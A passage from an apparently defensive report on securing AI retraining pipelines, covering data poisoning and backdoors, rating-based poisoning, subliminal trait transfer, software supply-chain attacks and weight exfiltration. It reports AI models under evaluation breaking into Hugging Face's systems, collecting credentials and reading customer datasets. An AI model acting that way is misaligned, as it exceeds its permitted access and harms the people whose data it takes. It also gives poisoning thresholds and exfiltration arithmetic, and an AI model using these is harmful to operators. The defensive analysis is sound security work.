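The 250-document result comes from models trained from scratch, but the support company fine-tunes a finished model. Souly and colleagues also ran fine-tuning experiments, which often required fewer poisoned examples. Teaching GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German with an 80% success rate took 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

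The number of poisoned examples needed also depended on the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights. On a dataset of 1,000 examples, the attack needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest rate tested and 90 at the lowest.

In experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, poisoned examples worked best when the researchers spread them evenly through the dataset. Examples at the beginning mostly lost their effect as the model then trained on clean data. Examples at the end worked well if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate stayed constant, but not if the rate fell towards zero, as it does in many training runs.

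The support company could therefore have a problem after one week, or never. An attacker who contributes steadily would spread the poison roughly evenly, which is the pattern that worked best. But Souly and colleagues wrote both the questions and the answers in their poisoned examples, while a customer writes only the questions. The five-week calculation shows how poison accumulates but doesn't predict when the company's model will fail.

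### Malware detectors that keep learning

Security companies have used retraining loops for years because they see hundreds of thousands of new malicious programs a day, far too many to label by hand. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, tested what happens when an attacker feeds disguised malware into such a loop. They added features of harmless programs to malware without breaking it, then retrained a detector on the altered programs.

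The clean detector caught 94.7% of malware. After the researchers added lightly disguised files, which made up 2.85% of the training data, it caught only 86.0%. Heavily disguised files did much less damage, with the detector still catching 93.1% when they made up 6.73% of the training data.

These losses occurred when the loop labelled the disguised files as harmless, but the detector's performance stayed stable when the labels were correct. This suggests that a company should use its limited human review time to check the labels.

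The detector missed more malware, but its false alarm rate fell from 3.2% to 0.9%. Its AUROC stayed at 0.992, so it could still rank malicious files above harmless ones almost as well as before. If the company noticed the problem, it might recover much of the loss simply by lowering the score at which the detector raises an alarm.

Dolejš and colleagues also built a filter from three models that examine different features of a file. A file enters the training data only if all three agree on it. The filter stopped 95.6% of the heavily disguised files, but it kept only 84.5% of the clean data. At that rate, the support company would throw away about 15,000 legitimate conversations a week. The heavily disguised files were also the ones that did little harm. The researchers say the lightly disguised files are easy to detect too, but they don't report a percentage.

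They poisoned the detector only once and left repeated poisoning to future work. Their experiment therefore shows the effect of bad labels but not how the damage builds up from week to week.

*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) examines how a retraining loop might get bad labels. Many malware datasets take their labels from antivirus software, so an attacker can look for files that the software labels wrongly and let the loop collect them. The researchers chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets and tested eight detectors. They could make a chosen malicious program pass as harmless or a harmless one look malicious. Having a harmless program flagged as malicious could ruin its developer's business. The attack worked when the labels came from a single antivirus product.

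### Poisoning through ratings

A customer of the support company can't write the model's answers, but can poison the model by rating them, as *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs-up whenever it picks the false one. Training on these ratings makes the model more likely to produce the false statement.

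The random choice is important because the attacker can reward the false statement only if the model sometimes produces it, and training would change little if the model already produced it every time.

Hillel and colleagues simulated this with Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Each training set in the table contained 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them poisoned. The researchers then tested the model with multiple-choice and ordinary open questions.

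| What the attacker promoted | Multiple choice before the attack | Multiple choice after the attack | Open questions after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 5% | 65% | Mostly unaffected |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% | Mostly unaffected |
| Insecure program code | Not reported | 53% | 60% |

Honest feedback from other users didn't weaken the attack much. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed in any of these experiments.

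The results for open questions are more relevant, because customers don't ask a support model multiple-choice questions. On open questions, the false facts had little effect until the researchers poisoned 5,000 of the 10,000 ratings, and even then they appeared in only 16% of answers. The insecure code was easier to introduce. It left out a check on a website's identity, which programmers often do, so the model could already write both versions and the ratings only had to change which one it tended to write.

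For the support company, bad advice that its model already gives occasionally is therefore a greater concern than invented facts. If the model sometimes tells customers to turn off a security setting to fix a problem, and grateful customers approve the answer, the retraining loop could make this the model's standard answer even without an attacker.

Hillel and colleagues tested small open models and couldn't examine the safeguards of commercial services. They also tried another training method and called its results comparable, but the reported figures were much lower, at 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions. The attack's strength seems to depend a lot on how a company trains on its ratings.

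### Traits that pass through unrelated text

The other half of each conversation comes from the company's own model. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through text that has nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) sets out the usual experiment:

1. The researchers give a model, the teacher, an instruction to love cats.
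2. They ask it to continue sequences of numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. They fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining numbers. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

A person reading the numbers would find nothing to remove. Ordinary prose can also carry a trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased other people's sentences, and the researchers kept only the faithful paraphrases. The student model's preference for dolphins rose by about 19 percentage points, and by about 18 when the sentences contradicted that preference. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in eight further tasks,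 including news summaries.

A preference for a particular animal is harmless, and researchers use it because it is easy to measure. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Cloud and colleagues transmitted misaligned behaviour in a similar way.

Most of the evidence for the effect comes from a teacher and student that started as the same model, and results are mixed when the two started as different models. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* also cites work showing that the training and test prompts need some shared context. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* argues that the effect is a by-product of LoRA, a popular method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If so, a company might avoid the problem by fine-tuning all the weights, but researchers have proposed several other explanations.

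*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that followed seven traits through several rounds of training on model-written text, the setup closest to a retraining loop. The traits usually faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse, which a company might notice.

The support company meets the main condition because its loop trains a model on answers from an earlier version of the same model. A better content filter is unlikely to help. Another idea is data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, but *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that it doesn't work reliably. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model wrote each text and testing that model for bad traits. This is more practical because the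 company can test a model directly even when its answers look harmless.

### Limits per contributor and quarantine

The company can limit how many conversations it accepts from each customer. With a limit of five a week, an attacker would need 200 accounts to submit the 1,000 malicious conversations in the example. This is a serious obstacle if every account belongs to a paying customer, but not if anyone can register with an email address. The distillation campaigns in the previous section used thousands of accounts.

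A weekly limit also lets a patient attacker build up a large total, since one account could submit 260 conversations in a year. If the company keeps its old data, the limit should apply to everything it keeps. With a total limit of ten conversations per customer and a filter that stops 95%, an attacker would need about 500 accounts to get 250 conversations past the filter. However, the company would learn less from its most active customers, who may ask the most useful questions.

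Quarantine means holding new data for a while before training on it, much as Carlini and colleagues recommended for Wikipedia. Anthropic describes poisoning as somewhat "defense-favored" because the defender can inspect the data after the attacker has chosen the poisoned examples. Automatically training on data as soon as it arrives removes this advantage.

The quarantine helps only if the company uses it to look for groups of accounts that ask nearly identical questions or rate the same kind of answer, and to delete the contributions of any account it bans. A two-week delay is probably acceptable for a support model, but it would defeat the purpose of a loop like Cursor's, which takes only five hours.

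### Why a test from the same stream can fail

The simplest way to test the new model is to set aside some of the week's conversations. Suppose the company holds out 10% of the data that passes its filter for testing. If the filter lets all the honest conversations through, the test set has 9,905 conversations. About five of them are poisoned, with the attacker's answer labeled as correct.

Only a model that has learned the backdoor gets those five right, so it scores 0.05 percentage points higher than an otherwise equal model that hasn't. The difference is tiny, but it favours the wrong model, and a bigger test set from the same source would not change that.

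Slow changes are also hard to detect. If customers gradually reward the model for promising refunds that the company doesn't offer, the expected answers in the test change along with the model. Each week's version matches that week's customer feedback, so the score stays high even when the model behaves very differently from the original.

A fixed test set avoids both problems. The company's staff write the questions, check the expected answers and keep the set where the loop can't change it. They can then compare every new version with both the original model and last week's. Dolejš and colleagues similarly tested their detector on files they had kept out of the incoming data. If they had used mislabelled files from the poisoned feed, calling malware harmless would have counted as a correct answer.

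A fixed test can still miss a backdoor, because the staff don't know the trigger. The poisoned models in the work by Hu and colleagues and by Hillel and colleagues easily passed general tests. The test also goes out of date as the company's products change, and if the company tries enough model versions on the same questions, a bad one may pass by luck. The company therefore also needs a fresh sample of conversations each week, labeled by its own staff instead of by customers.

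### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the company first gives the new model to a small share of its customers. If 1% of 100,000 weekly conversations go to the new version, the company sees 1,000 of them before it decides. This is enough to notice that the model has become rude or has started to recommend the wrong product. A fault that affects one conversation in a thousand still has a 37% chance of appearing in none of them. A backdoor is even less likely to appear, since the attacker can wait until the release is complete to use the trigger.

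The company shouldn't rely on thumbs-up ratings to judge this trial. The people who poisoned the training data could also give a thumbs-up to the model trained on it, and honest customers may prefer an answer that promises them a refund. Complaints, refund costs and a sample of conversations that staff have read are harder to manipulate.

Rollback means returning to an earlier version when a release goes wrong. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. Hillel and colleagues cite that case as an example of the risk of learning from user feedback.

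Restoring last week's model may not be enough. If the backdoor becomes noticeable in the fifth week of the example, the fourth week's model has already trained on 200 of the 250 poisoned conversations. The company has to find the attacker's first contribution and restore a version from before it. To do this, the company needs a record of who contributed each conversation and which versions trained on it, and a copy of every version. At Cursor's pace, a problem that takes a week to notice would affect more than 30 versions.

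The company also has to delete the attacker's conversations before it restarts the loop, or the next model will learn from them again. Honest customers' conversations from the same weeks are also a problem, because the bad model wrote the answers. If subliminal learning works outside the laboratory, even normal-looking answers could pass its behaviour on to the restored model. The safest course is to leave out every answer that a withdrawn version wrote.

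## Software, credentials and sandboxes in the training pipeline

The programs that run the retraining can do harm much sooner than a poisoned conversation can. If one of them installs a malicious package or opens a malicious dataset, an attacker may be able to take over the machine the same night, copy the support tickets and replace the model.

### A chain of programs with credentials

Software companies often automate their releases with continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD). When a developer changes the code, a series of programs tests it, builds it and publishes the result. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues explain in *SecMLOps* (2026) that machine learning teams add continuous training, so the same pipeline also retrains the model.

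Nobody is there to type a password at three in the morning, so the programs hold credentials of their own. The support company's pipeline might look like this:

| Program | What it does | What its credentials must allow |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Starts the other programs every week | Starting machines and giving them credentials |
| Package installer | Downloads the libraries the other programs use | Nothing, if the packages are public |
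| Data workers | Filter and convert the week's conversations | Reading the conversation database and writing to the training set |
| Training job | Fine-tunes the model | Reading the training set and adding a checkpoint to the registry |
| Model registry | Stores every version and records which one customers get | Updating the inference server |

The package installer needs no credentials, but it is one of the most dangerous programs in the table because the code it downloads runs inside the other programs and can use their credentials.

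An attacker who controls one program can often gain the permissions of the next, most simply through a shared environment. Every program started in the same environment can read its environment variables, including any credentials stored there. A data worker can then read the credential for updating the inference server, which it never needs.

Separate environments don't completely solve this, because the programs also exchange files. If the training job loads its data with pickle, a compromised data worker can put code in the file, and the code will run with the training job's permissions. Programs may also share a physical machine, and anyone who takes control of the machine controls all of them.

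Zhang and colleagues divide the human work among eight roles. For example, a data engineer manages the data pipeline and a DevOps engineer looks after CI/CD. This division gives little protection if the programs they maintain all run under one account.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, an intruder moved along a chain like this at Hugging Face, which runs software to process the datasets on its site. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gives the sequence:

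1. The intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit two features of the processing software. One was a loader that could run code supplied from outside. The other was a template in the dataset's configuration, which the software evaluated as an instruction.
2. The intruder's code ran on a processing worker.
3. From the worker, the intruder gained control of the node, the machine on which the worker was running.
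4. The intruder collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services and server clusters.
5. With those credentials, the intruder entered several internal clusters.

OpenAI announced on 21 July that the intruder was a combination of its own models, which it had been evaluating (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

Hugging Face published a more detailed timeline on 27 July. According to the security company Elastic, the first attack disclosed files and the second then ran code, both through the same loader, which took its settings from the dataset's configuration. The first attack relied on HDF5, a data format that Keras also used for its older models. An HDF5 file can refer to data stored in another file. A loader that follows this reference without checking it may read one of the worker's own files and return the contents as if they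 belonged to the dataset.

The intrusion lasted about four and a half days, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Forlini reports that the intruder took roughly 17,600 actions, most of which failed. An automated attacker can easily persist through thousands of failures that would exhaust a human, so a pipeline protected only by being tedious to break into is less secure than it used to be.

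Hugging Face detected the intrusion from a combination of security alerts, which its monitoring software sorts with a language model. It then analysed the intruder's actions with an open-weight model on its own servers, closed the two routes, rebuilt the affected nodes and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alert system so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

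The intruder had read some internal datasets and obtained several credentials. On 16 July, Hugging Face was still checking whether this had affected customers. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected its account of how long the campaign lasted and what the datasets were. Schneier (2026) reports the eventual finding in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*: the intruder had accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected with the evaluation, and some technical records of search queries.

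Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and it verified that its published packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) were clean. Finding no tampering doesn't prove that the intruder lacked permission to tamper. The support company doesn't need to rely on Hugging Face's search if it pinned its model to a commit before 9 July.

### Why processing a dataset counts as running code

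At Hugging Face, a dataset could determine what the program loading it did, although engineers tend to think of datasets as input. Chizhik (2026), in *Hugging Face Hacked*, points out that both exploited features were there for convenience. A loader that accepts custom code can open unusual datasets without anyone at Hugging Face writing new software, much as trust_remote_code lets a library load an unusual model.

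Chizhik concludes that anyone who processes outside data is running an execution environment and needs the same controls they would apply to a CI runner, a machine that automatically builds and tests code. The comparison is useful, though it may overstate how well CI runners are secured. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told SC Media that dataset pipelines get the same scrutiny as CI/CD hooks and build functions, "which is almost none".

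It is safer to assume that a dataset from outside can run code, and to give the worker that opens it only permissions that would be safe to give a stranger. Some datasets, such as plain-text tables, can't run code, but the people who run a pipeline rarely know every format and optional feature that its loaders support.

The support company's own conversations are mostly text, so they pose little risk of this kind. The risk rises if customers can attach files, which need more complicated software to open, or if an engineer adds a public dataset to improve the model's general knowledge.

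### PyTorch and Ultralytics

Packages are a more familiar way for outside code to enter a pipeline. A package often needs other packages, called its dependencies, and the installer downloads them automatically. Most Python packages come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), where anyone can publish.

PyTorch publishes experimental "nightly" versions through its own index. In December 2022, one of their dependencies, torchtriton, was available there but not on PyPI, so an attacker uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the same name. The installer gave PyPI priority and downloaded the attacker's version. Users were exposed because they trusted the installer to choose the right source, not because of an error in PyTorch's code.

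The malicious package read environment variables, the keys used to log in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. It sent this data out in DNS queries, which computers normally use to look up the address of a website. A firewall that blocks ordinary uploads may still allow these queries. The code ran only when a program imported the package, which PyTorch didn't do by default, so installing it didn't necessarily mean losing data.

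PyTorch learned of the package on 30 December, about five days after users started receiving it. It renamed the dependency and registered the new name on PyPI with a dummy package so nobody else could take it. According to Wiz (2022), the uploader claimed to have had no malicious intent and to have deleted the data. Users couldn't check this, so replacing their keys was still sensible.

Two years later, attackers compromised the process that built a package from Ultralytics, the company behind the YOLO image models. Ultralytics built and published its software with GitHub's automation service, which reused cached files from earlier runs to save time. The attackers put malicious code in the cache, and the legitimate workflow included it in the release, as PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains.

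Malicious code in the Ultralytics Python package installed a cryptocurrency miner, and the infected versions were available for over 12 hours in total (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, 2024). Users noticed their processors running at full capacity. Somebody also found that the code on PyPI didn't match the code on GitHub (Gooding, *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning*, 2024).

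The maintainers quickly released a fix, but it contained the same malicious code. Safety's *Critical Supply Chain Attack Targets Ultralytics AI Library* attributes this to the attackers' continued access to the build environment. Two days later, the attackers published two more malicious versions with a stolen PyPI token.

The first malicious releases had valid attestations because the project's real workflow had published them, but the later ones had none. Investigators could therefore tell that the first attack had happened in the source code or the build, and that the second had bypassed the workflow. However, an automatic check for a valid attestation would have accepted the first releases.

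### LiteLLM

LiteLLM lets a program use language models from many companies through a single interface. In March 2026, attackers reached it through a security scanner.

The scanner was Trivy, which many companies run in their CI/CD pipelines. Attackers had compromised it through an automated workflow on GitHub (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026, *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*). An outsider can trigger this type of workflow by proposing a change to the code, yet it can run with the project's own permissions.

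LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy to check its software before each release. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, identify three decisions that made this dangerous:

- The pipeline downloaded Trivy without specifying an exact version, so it could pick up a compromised one.
- Every step ran in the same environment, so the scanner could read credentials meant for other steps.
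- The credentials for publishing LiteLLM were permanent and stored in environment variables.

On 24 March, attackers used stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. They didn't change the source code on GitHub, so anyone who reviewed it there would have found nothing wrong. The second version included a file that ran whenever Python started, even if the user's program never imported LiteLLM (Coopersmith, 2026, *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*).

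The malicious code looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys and access tokens for server clusters. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that contained LiteLLM's name but didn't belong to the company, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

A bug in the malware led to its discovery. The malware kept starting new copies of itself until it crashed a machine at FutureSearch, whose researchers discovered the problem at 11:48 UTC, according to the security company Integrity360. Trend Micro also attributes the discovery to this bug. The attackers then flooded the public discussion of the problem using automated accounts and closed it using maintainers' accounts. Without the bug, the malware would probably have stayed available for longer.

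LiteLLM says the malicious versions were live for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, which is hard to reconcile with a discovery 69 minutes after 10:39. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine, which fits better, although Integrity360's timeline implies nearly three hours.

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions in 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM normally has 15 to 20 million installations a week, or roughly 226,000 to 302,000 in that amount of time, so PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations took the latest version automatically. The number of victims can't be inferred from the download count, because one automated system can install the same package many times.

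One confirmed victim was Mercor, which supplies training data to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup*, 2026). Meta suspended its work with Mercor. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that the attackers may also have obtained information about how Mercor's customers train their models. Those customers could have been affected without installing LiteLLM, because they had shared information with a supplier that used it.

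The LiteLLM compromise was one stage of a longer campaign. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy on 19 March through other developer tools to LiteLLM, and then to the telnyx package on 27 March. Attackers can use credentials stolen in one compromise to carry out the next, so they can continue as long as they find new tokens.

In May, attackers in a different campaign published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones, including Mistral AI's official package. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* on that attack, LiteLLM escaped this time because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of using Mistral's package. Companies can reduce their exposure to such attacks by removing packages they don't need.

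### Sandboxes for models that use tools

Training can also create a boundary around the model itself. A model learning to use tools might write a program, run it and receive a reward if the program works. The developers can't know beforehand what the program will do, so they have the model run it in a sandbox.

A completely isolated sandbox isn't very useful, because the model's program may need a package to run and data to work on. Developers therefore connect the sandbox to a service that supplies them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI* (2026) describes one test environment whose only connection to the internet was indirect, through software that fetched packages from public registries and kept copies. This is more restrictive than open internet access, but the sandbox is still connected to the outside through the shared service.

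Material can travel both ways over that connection. A malicious package can come in from a public registry. If the sandboxes can also write to the service's store of copies, code in one sandbox can leave a file there that another sandbox later uses, similar to what happened with the Ultralytics cache. A program in a sandbox also chooses text that goes into its package requests. If the service forwards a request to a public registry, that text leaves the company, much as data left PyTorch users' machines in DNS queries.

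The package service needs the same protection as a server that faces the internet, because it accepts requests from untrusted code and has network access that the code lacks. A safer design is for the developers to choose the packages in advance and give each sandbox a read-only copy, so that they can remove the outside connection. The drawbacks are that the model fails any task that needs a package they didn't include, and that somebody has to keep the collection up to date.

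The program's output and score must also cross a trust boundary, from the sandbox to the training job. The job should accept them only as plain text or numbers, never as pickle files.

Suppose the support company wants to train its model to look up orders. The model could learn this in a sandbox connected to a copy of the order database filled with invented orders. If the sandbox were connected to the real database, a badly written query might change or expose customers' orders, and the sandbox would need a database password that could be stolen.

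### Pinned packages and short-lived credentials

Pinning would have protected most users from the LiteLLM attack. The company's official container image was unaffected because it specified exact versions of its dependencies. PyPI recommends a lock file, which lists each package's version and hash. A list of versions alone is weaker because it has no hashes to check. The company should also pin the tools that run in its pipeline, including its security scanner.

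As with a pinned model, the locked version may have been malicious from the start, and the company eventually has to update. PyPI suggests a cooldown, which makes the installer ignore versions that are only a few days old. A three-day cooldown would have blocked the malicious LiteLLM versions and the telnyx ones, which PyPI quarantined after 3 hours and 42 minutes. But it wouldn't have protected everyone in the PyTorch case, where the malicious package went unnoticed for about five days.

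Cooldowns also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI recommends an exception for those. They also depend on somebody finding the malware during the wait. If every user waited three days, a bug like the one at FutureSearch wouldn't crash anyone's machine until the third day. But PyPI has researchers who scan new releases, so discovery doesn't depend entirely on early users.

Pinning wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, because the malicious code came from a dataset. Short-lived credentials help with both kinds of attack because a stolen credential soon expires. PyPI's Trusted Publishing, for example, recognises a project's release workflow and gives it a temporary token for each release, so the project doesn't have to store a permanent one.

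Ultralytics already used temporary tokens at the time of the attack, but its workflow could still access an old permanent token. The attackers used that token for the second round of releases. A company that adopts temporary tokens therefore also has to revoke its permanent ones.

Temporary tokens don't stop malware that acts immediately. A compromised scanner could use a release token within seconds if both were in the same environment. A training job that runs for three days also needs a program to renew any token that expires after an hour, and an attacker who controls that program can keep getting new tokens.

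### Separate workers and the right to release

The most direct lesson from the Hugging Face intrusion is to process outside data on machines that have no valuable credentials. A separate container on a shared machine may not be enough, because the intruder moved from the worker to the node. The support company could process each batch in a small virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), copy out the cleaned text, and delete the machine. This would add some delay and expense, which are easily acceptable for a weekly job.

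The company should also block outgoing connections from these workers by default, allowing only those a job needs. This would have stopped the LiteLLM malware from sending stolen data to an unfamiliar address. The rule has to cover DNS queries too. Blocking only addresses with a bad reputation would be much weaker, since the Hugging Face intruder ran part of the operation from ordinary public services.

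These controls don't prevent a compromised training job from altering the model, because training is meant to alter it. The company can still stop the job from releasing the altered model. The job should be able to add checkpoints to the registry, but a different account should decide which checkpoint customers get. To decide, that account would need the test results and the hash of the exact checkpoint that passed.

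LiteLLM made a similar change after the attack. Dholakia and Jaff planned separate environments for security scans, publishing and two kinds of tests. A compromised scanner would then have no publishing credentials to steal. But separation fails if the release step uses files that less trusted steps can change, as happened with the shared cache at Ultralytics.

PyPI also recommends that a person approve each release. The support company could manage this once a week, but a five-hour loop like Cursor's would need about 34 approvals a week, many of them at night. People who approve that many releases may soon stop reading the results. A fast loop could instead release automatically within fixed limits, such as 1% of customers, and require a person's approval before everyone else gets the new model.

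## Weights and data that leave the secure environment

The release account described in the previous section controls which checkpoint customers use, but not where the checkpoint file goes. The weights and the support tickets can leave the company's machines. Once somebody else has a copy of either, the company usually can't take it back the way it can roll back a bad release.

### Four departures

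| Departure | Example | Can the company reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | An intruder copies the fine-tuned weights | No, it can only stop further copying |
| Deliberate publication | The company puts its model on a hub | No, once anyone has downloaded it |
| Shipping to customers' devices | The company builds a small model into its phone app | Only on devices that install an update, and not if someone has copied the file |
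| Sending to a rented machine or hosted service | Tickets and weights go to a cloud provider for fine-tuning | Partly, because the provider can delete its copies, but the company can't easily check that it did |

A company can't disable stolen weights the way it can replace a stolen password. The thief can run the model without the company's gateway, logs or limits. RAND, a US research organisation, wrote in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

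Publishing a model's weights has the same result as having them stolen. RAND points out that once a model is public, guarding individual copies is pointless. Legal takedown requests can remove some copies, though a small model on a laptop is much harder to find than one in a commercial data centre. The requests probably work best against large or heavily used models, which NTIA, a US government agency, says are more likely to run in such data centres.

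### Models on customers' devices

Running the model on a customer's phone improves the customer's privacy because their questions don't have to go to the company. NTIA mentions healthcare and finance as industries where this can matter, but it also notes that the developer is less able to monitor how people use the model.

Shipping the model to phones would also remove most of the protections around the support company's inference endpoint. A phone's owner can query the model without limit and read the probabilities that the company's API does not return. Encrypting the model file helps only a little, because the phone has to decrypt the weights to use them. A determined owner has a good chance of finding the key or copying the decrypted weights from memory.

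The company should therefore treat a shipped model as a published one. Every copy contains any tickets the model has memorised, and an update can't erase them from a file someone has saved. The company could train the phone model only on text it would be willing to publish, such as its help pages, and keep the model trained on tickets on its own server.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report proposed five security levels for models that a company wants to keep secret. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker, which RAND calls an operational capacity (OC) category.

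| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks (OC1) | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or take easy opportunities (OC2) | Weights stored only on servers, encrypted transfers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them harder |
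| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups (OC4) | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Storage on a completely isolated network |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The number of independent layers of security also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

RAND based the scheme on interviews with 32 experts and a list of 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND said that SL5 was not possible in 2024. The levels are therefore a useful summary of expert opinion, but nobody has tested whether a system that meets SL4 stops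 the attackers it is meant to stop.

RAND also warns that strong security in one area doesn't compensate for a gap in another. A well-guarded registry doesn't protect the weights if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. The support company keeps every old version for rollbacks and may leave more copies on the rented machines, so it has to watch for less secure copies.

In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections, called the ASL-3 Standard, with its Claude Opus 4 model, though it hadn't yet established that the model needed them. Anthropic describes more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. For example, two people have to authorise access to the weights.

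This sounds close to SL3 but doesn't match it exactly. RAND puts insiders in the same class as criminal syndicates, while Anthropic said it was still improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. Anthropic didn't claim a RAND level in the announcement, which is the company's own account of its security. Even if that account is accurate, it doesn't include a promise of the protection against state-sponsored groups that SL4 requires.

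### The arithmetic of outbound limits

One of Anthropic's controls is a limit on egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the environment where the weights are. Weights are unusually large for something worth stealing, so a slow connection can delay a thief by weeks. The calculation is

time = size of the weights in bits ÷ outbound rate in bits per second

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. Sending it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

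| Outbound limit | One trillion parameters | The same model, compressed eightfold | Eight billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 17 minutes | 1 minute |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.8 hours | 11 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 28 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 12 days | 18 hours |

The delay is useful only if somebody notices the theft in the meantime. If the company has a 5% chance of noticing on any given day, the thief has less than a 1% chance of finishing a 93-day transfer undetected. If the daily chance is only 0.1%, the thief succeeds about 91% of the time. Anthropic therefore combines its limits with monitoring, so that its systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. It called these controls "preliminary" in 2025 and said introducing them had also helped it understand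 how data leaves its systems.

The last column shows why the support company can't rely on the same method. If its model has eight billion parameters, even the strictest limit in the table delays a thief by less than a day. The tickets are smaller, and a million of them at 2,000 characters each would take under five hours to transfer at 1 megabit per second without compression. A stolen password would take no noticeable time.

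### Can a service work within the limit?

RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harm legitimate use.

Part of the answer depends on what the model produces. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate how much data an average user receives each day. If the traffic were spread evenly over the day, their estimates imply that a connection of 1 megabit per second could serve:

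- about 360,000 people who each receive ten pages of text
- about 7,000 people who also receive one image
- about 350 people who also receive half an hour of speech
- nine people who also receive half an hour of video

A strict limit is therefore realistic for a text service but not for a video service on the same connection. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the ones that turn its output into speech or images, so that only the speech and image servers need a fast connection to the outside.

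*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) adds that text is generally easier to compress than weights, so a provider could compress its answers and then lower the limit on outgoing data. This would slow a thief more than the provider's customers. The paper also proposes that the most capable models send only very short answers to a weaker model, which would write the full text.

### Compression, insiders and removal by hand

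Brown and colleagues found that a thief can compress a model's weights much further than usual if willing to retrain the model afterwards to repair the damage. They conclude that compression could shorten the time a theft takes from months to days.

Their headline figures of 16 to 100 times assume weights of two bytes each, so the gain is half as large for the one-byte weights in the table. They ran full tests on only two small models. A model with 1.5 billion parameters lost less than two points on a general knowledge test when compressed to about one bit per parameter. One with 7 billion fell from 70.5 to 48.5 at one and a half bits, though it got much less retraining. The suggestion that larger models compress better comes from measuring how far the weights moved, not from testing the compressed models. An eightfold reduction is therefore plausible but not established for a trillion-parameter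 model, and a company that sets a limit should allow for that possibility.

Brown and colleagues also tested a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records where and when each copy was stored. It survived further fine-tuning, but they didn't test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. A watermark can help a company trace how weights were stolen and block that route, but it doesn't recover the weights.

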